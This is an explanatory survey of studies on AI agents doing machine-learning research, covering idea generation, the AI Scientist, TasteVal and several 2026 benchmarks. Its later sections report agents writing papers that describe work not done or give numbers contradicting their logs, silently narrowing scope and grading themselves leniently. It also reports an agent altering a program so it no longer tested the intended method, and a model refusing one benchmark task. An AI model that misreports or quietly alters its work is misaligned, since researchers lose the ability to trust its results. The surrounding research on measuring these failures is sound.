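Agents still stop early. On PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three of their ten hours, and when the researchers allowed 20 hours, agents often finished in well under ten. Within each scaffold, longer runs tended to score higher, although Claude Opus 4.5's results levelled off after about five hours.

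Identical runs also give different results. In the airline study, the standard deviation between runs of a typical pairing was 0.0107, larger than the gap of 0.0095 between the best and worst pairings' averages. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared pairings that used the same model, with three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimate that reliably detecting the differences they saw between agents would take 39 to 113 runs of each. Switching to a larger model clearly improved the average, but the larger model would still have scored worse in 28% of comparisons based on a single run of each.

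## Helping with machine-learning research

An engineer who lowers the average error on the house-price table from $30,000 to $25,000 is improving a score that somebody else chose. A researcher also has to choose the question, the experiment and the standard of success. For example, a researcher might ask whether column names help a language model make features only when a table is small. To answer that, the researcher has to pick the tables, compare runs with and without the names, repeat the runs often enough to see how much of the difference is due to chance, and judge whether the result would hold elsewhere.

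For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI. They described a cycle of creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. Six stressed that planning and hypotheses are extremely important, although these seem to take little time. All eight said that coding and debugging take a lot of time. An assistant that only writes code can therefore save many hours, but it can't make up for an uninteresting research question.

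### Ideas on paper

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large blind comparison of research proposals from a language model and from experts. The proposals covered seven topics, such as reducing factual errors, and all were for new ways of prompting language models, which take few resources to test.

For each topic, a scaffold retrieved up to 120 papers and prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to generate 4,000 short ideas. It removed near-duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament, in which the model repeatedly chose the better of two proposals. Separately, 49 researchers wrote one proposal each, spending 5.5 hours on average. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style to hide its source. In a small check, experts who tried to tell the human proposals from the AI ones were right half the time.

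In the main comparison, 79 expert reviewers scored the proposals from 1 to 10. Claude's ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty, compared with 4.84 for the researchers' ideas, and the difference was statistically significant in three tests. Claude's ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility (6.34 against 6.61) and slightly higher overall (4.85 against 4.68), but chance could explain both differences.

The model beat proposals that were probably not the researchers' best work. Of the 49 writers, 37 came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it in the top 43% of their past ideas. The reviewers also gave little weight to feasibility. Their overall scores had a correlation of 0.85 with how exciting they found a proposal, but only 0.10 with its feasibility.

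Claude also repeated itself, and only about 200 of its 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct. Few new ideas were appearing by the end, so asking for more would have added little. Language models could not reliably pick out the good ideas either. Si and colleagues asked several models to separate the proposals that experts had rated highest from those they had rated lowest, and the most accurate model was right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts did little better at predicting one another's ratings, at 56%.

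### The same ideas after 100 hours of work

A proposal can sound new and exciting but fail when tried. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) therefore recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each received a random idea on a topic they had chosen, without knowing its source. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent 103 hours on average, and each wrote a short paper, which four or five new reviewers scored blind.

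The table shows the average scores of the 19 human and 24 AI ideas, before and after someone carried them out.

| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The study therefore shows that the AI ideas lost their early lead, but it doesn't establish that the human ideas were better.

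Some of the AI proposals were too ambitious to carry out as written. Six called for human judges, such as native speakers of several languages, but the researchers used automatic scoring instead to save time and money. Leaving out those six didn't change the result, however. A more important reason for it is probably that the first reviewers had to assume the methods would work. The second group could see how the methods performed, and complained of small improvements, missing comparisons and high computing costs.

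Both studies used a 2024 model and covered only prompting methods. Newer models still have trouble judging proposals. Anthropic built a benchmark called TASTE from 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and estimates that a human researcher agrees with its preferred answers 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, matched those answers 60% of the time. But TASTE measures agreement with experts before anyone has run the experiments, and the execution study shows how far such opinions can be from the outcome.

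### How the AI Scientist writes a paper

In August 2024, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI and its academic partners released a system that covers every step of machine-learning research, from the idea to the review of the paper. In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) describe it as the first to automate the whole process.

The user has to supply The AI Scientist with a template, which is a small working experiment with code for training a model and drawing charts. One template trains a small language model on Shakespeare. Another trains diffusion models, which learn to generate data by removing noise step by step, on simple two-dimensional shapes. The user also supplies one or two example ideas.

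The language model then proposes new ideas, writes a plan for each, and scores them for interest, novelty and feasibility. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of research papers, and discards ideas that look too similar to published work. Next, a coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs the experiment. If the code crashes or takes too long, Aider can retry up to four times. After each experiment, it takes notes and plans the next, for up to five rounds.

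Aider writes the paper from these notes, one section at a time, with instructions to use only real results. It adds references after up to 20 rounds of searching, removes repetition and fixes formatting errors. A separate reviewer based on GPT-4o then scores the paper using the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In principle, the reviews can guide the next batch of ideas, but Lu and colleagues skipped this in their experiments so they could work on many ideas at once.

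A batch of about 50 ideas took 12 hours on eight GPUs, and each finished paper cost less than $15. On the diffusion template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced 38 papers from 51 ideas, and GPT-4o produced 16 from 51. The system's own automated reviewer scored most of the papers well below the standard for publication. Claude's papers averaged 3.8, and the best received 6, which is about the average for papers that NeurIPS accepts.

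Lu and colleagues examined in detail one of the better papers written by their system, The AI Scientist. The paper proposed splitting a diffusion model into two branches, one for overall shape and one for fine detail. The code ran, the main numbers matched the logs, and the generated shapes looked better than the baseline's. But a coding mistake meant that the second branch didn't work as described, and the paper's explanation for the improvement was probably wrong. The paper also named the wrong type of GPU and reported an increase from 0.090 to 0.093 as a 3.3% improvement on a measure where lower was better. Lu and colleagues compared the system to an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea but may not understand why it worked.

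In MLR-Copilot, another system released that month, one agent reads existing papers and proposes ideas with experimental plans. A second finds code from earlier work, adapts it to the plan and can download models and data from Hugging Face, a public repository. It then runs the experiments, and a person can give advice while it fixes errors. The system does not write or review papers. Its developers tried it on five machine-learning research tasks.

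### An independent test

Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, tested the AI Scientist on a topic of their own, reducing the energy that recommender systems use. They used GPT-4o as the language model. A bachelor's student spent about 15 hours writing the template, which predicted film ratings.

The system proposed ten ideas and received two from the researchers. It marked all 12 as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known way of training on small portions of data. Its novelty check relied on keyword searches and missed papers that used exactly the same terms. Five of the 12 experiments never ran. The use of GPT-4o may partly explain this. In Sakana's diffusion test, GPT-4o completed experiments for only 17 of the 41 ideas that passed its novelty check, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 38 of 49.

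Some of the experiments that did run couldn't support their conclusions. One was meant to save energy by varying the number of folds in cross-validation, but the code kept the number fixed at two and never reran the standard method for comparison. The resulting paper still reported that the new method performed better. Another paper presented a cut in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as a gain in energy efficiency, without testing whether the difference was real or discussing the method's extra memory use.

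Four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". Beel and colleagues compare the papers to the work of an unmotivated undergraduate with a deadline, but they were impressed by the price. Each paper cost about $6 in language-model fees and took 3.5 hours of human work, excluding five hours of installation. The researchers tested only one dataset and one template, so the exact failure rates mean little. The kinds of mistakes are more informative, because several still resulted in a complete and plausible paper.

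### Whether a language model can review papers

Cheaply generated papers are useful only if someone can find the good ones, so Lu and colleagues also built an automated reviewer. They tested it on 500 papers submitted in 2022 to ICLR, another leading conference. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers) was 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at NeurIPS. The automated reviewer was more lenient, accepting 31% of the papers that should have been rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers.

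The reviewer did worse in other tests. In the first study by Si and colleagues, it agreed with the experts' ratings of proposals only 43% of the time, although it had been designed for finished papers. Beel and colleagues gave it ten papers written by people, five of which a conference had accepted. It rejected nine and accepted only one, which people had rejected. It also rejected all seven of the AI Scientist's papers but missed their most serious faults. It may have done better on ICLR papers partly because those decisions were public before GPT-4o was trained, so the model could have seen some of them.

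Other reviews by language models have a similar weakness. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that they focus too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews.

### A paper that passed peer review

Sakana's next version no longer needs a template. According to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025), experiments with the first version had often been short-sighted, so the new one searches a tree of programs, an approach inspired by AIDE. It moves through several stages of experiments and starts each stage from the best code so far.

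The team submitted three AI-generated papers to the ICLR 2025 workshop "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", with the organisers' agreement. R&D World (2025) reports that there were 43 submissions and that reviewers knew some might come from an AI, but not which. One of the three, which reported obstacles to a method for making neural networks generalise better, passed review with scores of 6, 7 and 6. According to Sakana AI, its average score was higher than that of 55% of the human papers. Sakana AI then withdrew the paper as planned.

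The accepted workshop paper was the first written entirely by an AI to pass the same review as human work, as far as Sakana knew when it announced the result in *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025). But workshops accept weaker papers than main conferences do, as Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in their later *Nature* paper, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*. The workshop abstract of *The AI Scientist-v2* adds that checking the system's output takes a lot of time and that the system has difficulty producing truly novel hypotheses. One acceptance from three submissions is too small a sample to estimate a success rate. Better models should help, since the *Nature* paper found that paper quality rises with the capability of the underlying model, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *AI Scientist (Sakana)*.

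### Inventing a method that works

Peer review depends on opinion, but a new method can also face an objective test. *MLRC-Bench* (2025) took seven research competitions on open problems, where an entrant needs a new method to do well. It measures how much of the distance from a baseline to the best human entrant an agent covers:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{agent's score} - \text{baseline score}}{\text{best human score} - \text{baseline score}}.$$

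The best agent, which used an experimental Gemini model from December 2024, closed 9.3% of the gap between the baseline and the best person. If the baseline's error on house prices were $40,000 and the best person's were $20,000, an agent at that level would have an error of about $38,100. The benchmark also used language models to rate how innovative the agents' methods were, but these ratings did not match how well the methods worked. The two studies by Si and colleagues found a similar pattern, in which the ideas that looked most novel on paper had the largest drop in ratings after people tried them.

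Competition winners are a very high standard for an agent. An alternative is to compare agents with experts who have the same limited resources. METR did this in 2024, and according to the AIDE paper, AIDE with o1-preview outperformed human experts on research-engineering tasks within a six-hour limit. A short limit favours an agent that writes and runs code quickly, so such a result is weak evidence of who chooses better experiments.

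### Choosing experiments as well as an expert

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure only how well a model chooses experiments. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and a fixed coding agent, Claude Opus 4.8, writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The model then decides what to try next. Each run is allowed 40 hours of computing on one H100 GPU and 120 hours of total time.

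The eight tasks include choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts. The researchers keep the details secret so that no future model can train on them. They recruited 24 people with relevant research experience, at least two per task, and paid each to study the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. The experts used the same coding agent but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best attempt on each task became the expert baseline.

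Jaffe and Sherburn compare two runs at $s^*$, the lower of their two final scores. The compute multiplier is

$$M = \frac{C_{\text{expert}}(s^*)}{C_{\text{model}}(s^*)},$$

where $C$ is the GPU time each run needed to reach that score, and the weaker run counts as having used its full 40 hours. If an expert ends with an error of $20,000 and the model gets there after 20 hours, $M$ is 40/20, or 2. If the model ends at $25,000 and the expert had reached that after 10 hours, $M$ is 10/40, or 0.25. They average over runs and tasks with a geometric mean, so that multipliers of 4 and 0.25 cancel out. For the newest models they measure the multiplier against Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert it to human terms.

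Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, had a multiplier of 0.07, and GPT-4 had 0.03. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

Final scores have improved much more slowly. Their distance from a naive baseline has doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two trends are compatible because progress usually slows during a run, so a small lead in quality can become a large lead in efficiency. Suppose the expert's error falls to $21,000 in 20 hours and to $20,000 in the next 20. A model that reaches $20,000 in 20 hours is only $1,000 ahead of the expert at that point, but it has matched the expert's 40-hour result in half the time and gets a multiplier of 2.

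The experts also had Opus 4.8 write their code, so the result doesn't compare Claude with people who work alone. Splitting design from coding doesn't seem to have put the models at a disadvantage, since Opus 4.8's multiplier was 0.80 when it did both jobs itself and 0.84 with the split. The comparison favored people in one respect, because an average expert run cost $9,123, including salary, while an average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282.

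Unlike most research on the largest models, each task fits on one GPU and has a clear score that the coding agent can compute in minutes. Results vary so much between tasks that the trend is more certain than any single model's multiplier, and Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks. The researchers also chose the problems, so TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can find a worthwhile research question itself.

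In one experiment, the researchers withheld the validation data and the exact measure of success on four tasks, so the model had to build its own test. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54 and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant, and the experts in the baseline had worked with the clear measure. But the drops are what one would expect if having a clear measure saves some of the work of research.

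### Novelty and noise

The best models on TasteVal mostly combined known methods. Jaffe and Sherburn used Claude Fable 5.0 to search the literature and sort 540 of the models' submissions by novelty. Weaker runs mainly tuned a standard recipe, while better ones combined several published methods, and some of the newest models changed a method's structure. Every part of the 540 submissions already existed in the literature, as did every part of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs.

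The experts' submissions had no such inventions either. About 72% of them combined published methods, 20% tuned an existing recipe and 8% modified one. A model can therefore beat experts on this benchmark without a new idea. This result doesn't show that people are more original than models, because inventing a method may not help on a well-defined task with 40 GPU hours.

People were better at interpreting results. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training). It also packed several training runs into one experiment and seldom gave up on an idea partway, whereas people usually changed one thing at a time. Fable 5.1 still had a multiplier of 1.7,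 so this carelessness didn't stop it from finding good solutions. The carelessness would matter more in a study meant to find out which change helped.

Models are getting better at predicting the results of experiments, which saves computing time because researchers can skip experiments with an obvious outcome. In one study, researchers gave models a description of an experiment and the earlier results from the same run, and asked them to predict its score. The simplest guess is that the next score will equal the last. The accuracy of the best models is about halfway between that of this guess and the maximum that random variation allows.

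### What researchers expected in 2024

All eight participants in Owen's interviews expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on coding and debugging, not on forming hypotheses or analysing results. Two expected that within five years agents would carry out experiments described in ordinary language. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected only a modest effect, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% an extremely optimistic upper bound.

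The two optimists' predictions were the most accurate, but even they expected progress to take longer than it did. Two years after the interviews, the coding agent in TasteVal does what they described, at least for experiments that fit on one GPU. Jaffe and Sherburn also cite reports from Anthropic and OpenAI that agents now automate a large amount of the research and development inside those companies. Neither piece of evidence measures productivity, so neither tests the pessimists' figure. Several participants also warned that companies might not have computing power to spare for agents, or that researchers need to write code themselves to understand their results.

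Most participants seem to have underestimated how soon models would plan experiments well. Owen's summary lists detailed planning as uncertain and the analysis of results as hard to automate, because analysis requires careful reasoning and high reliability. By late 2026, models could plan experiments on a given problem about as well as experts, but their analysis of results was still unreliable.

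### What was still hard in late 2026

High scores for research code can be misleading. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) points out that Qwen reports a score of 93% for its model Qwen3.8-Max on a test of writing code to replicate machine-learning papers. That test grades the code without running it or checking whether it reproduces the paper's results.

*PaperBenchX* (2026) asks agents to reproduce a key experiment from each of 93 published papers, mostly outside machine learning, in fields such as optics and chemistry. After the agent finishes, the evaluators delete its results, run its program from scratch and grade only the new output. The best of ten agents fully reproduced 14% of the experiments, and 71 of the 93 were not fully reproduced by any agent. With partial credit, the agents' average scores ranged from 28% to 59%. The agents often built and ran a simulation but failed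 to show that its output supported the paper's claim.

New research is even harder because there is no published answer to aim for. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 15 unpublished follow-ups that ten scientists proposed to their own papers. The scientists also listed the conditions that a good follow-up must meet. About half of the problems are exploratory, such as finding where a method fails. For each problem, the nine agents received the original paper, its code and data, the list of conditions and unlimited time.

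None of the agents' 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed the honesty check. Most often, a paper described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the agent's logs. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents passed on none. Lee and colleagues also saw agents reduce the scope of a project without saying so and check their own work too leniently. The standard is strict, because a paper fails if it misses a single condition. GPT-6 Astra also graded the papers and could have favoured its own. Even so, much stronger models were still inventing results, as the AI Scientist had in 2024.

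Agents do better when a researcher asks for one step at a time. ARE-bench consists of 75 requests from real projects, such as repairing a failed training run or adding a table to a paper. The agent gets the project's files as they were at the time of the request, including old drafts and failed attempts, plus a summary of earlier instructions that still apply. GPT-6.1 Sol met every requirement in 66% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 57%. The other five models scored below 40%. Designing experiments and running them were among the three hardest stages for all seven models.

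Many of the failures came from ignoring earlier decisions. Three of the weaker models passed about 69% of the tasks when Lin and colleagues checked only the requested output and general good practice. They passed 28% to 40% when the check also covered whether the work respected the project's history and files. In one task, two agents had to repair a training program based on a published method. Both got it running again, and the model was learning in both cases. But one agent had also changed how the program handled coordinates and measured errors, so the program no longer tested the published method.
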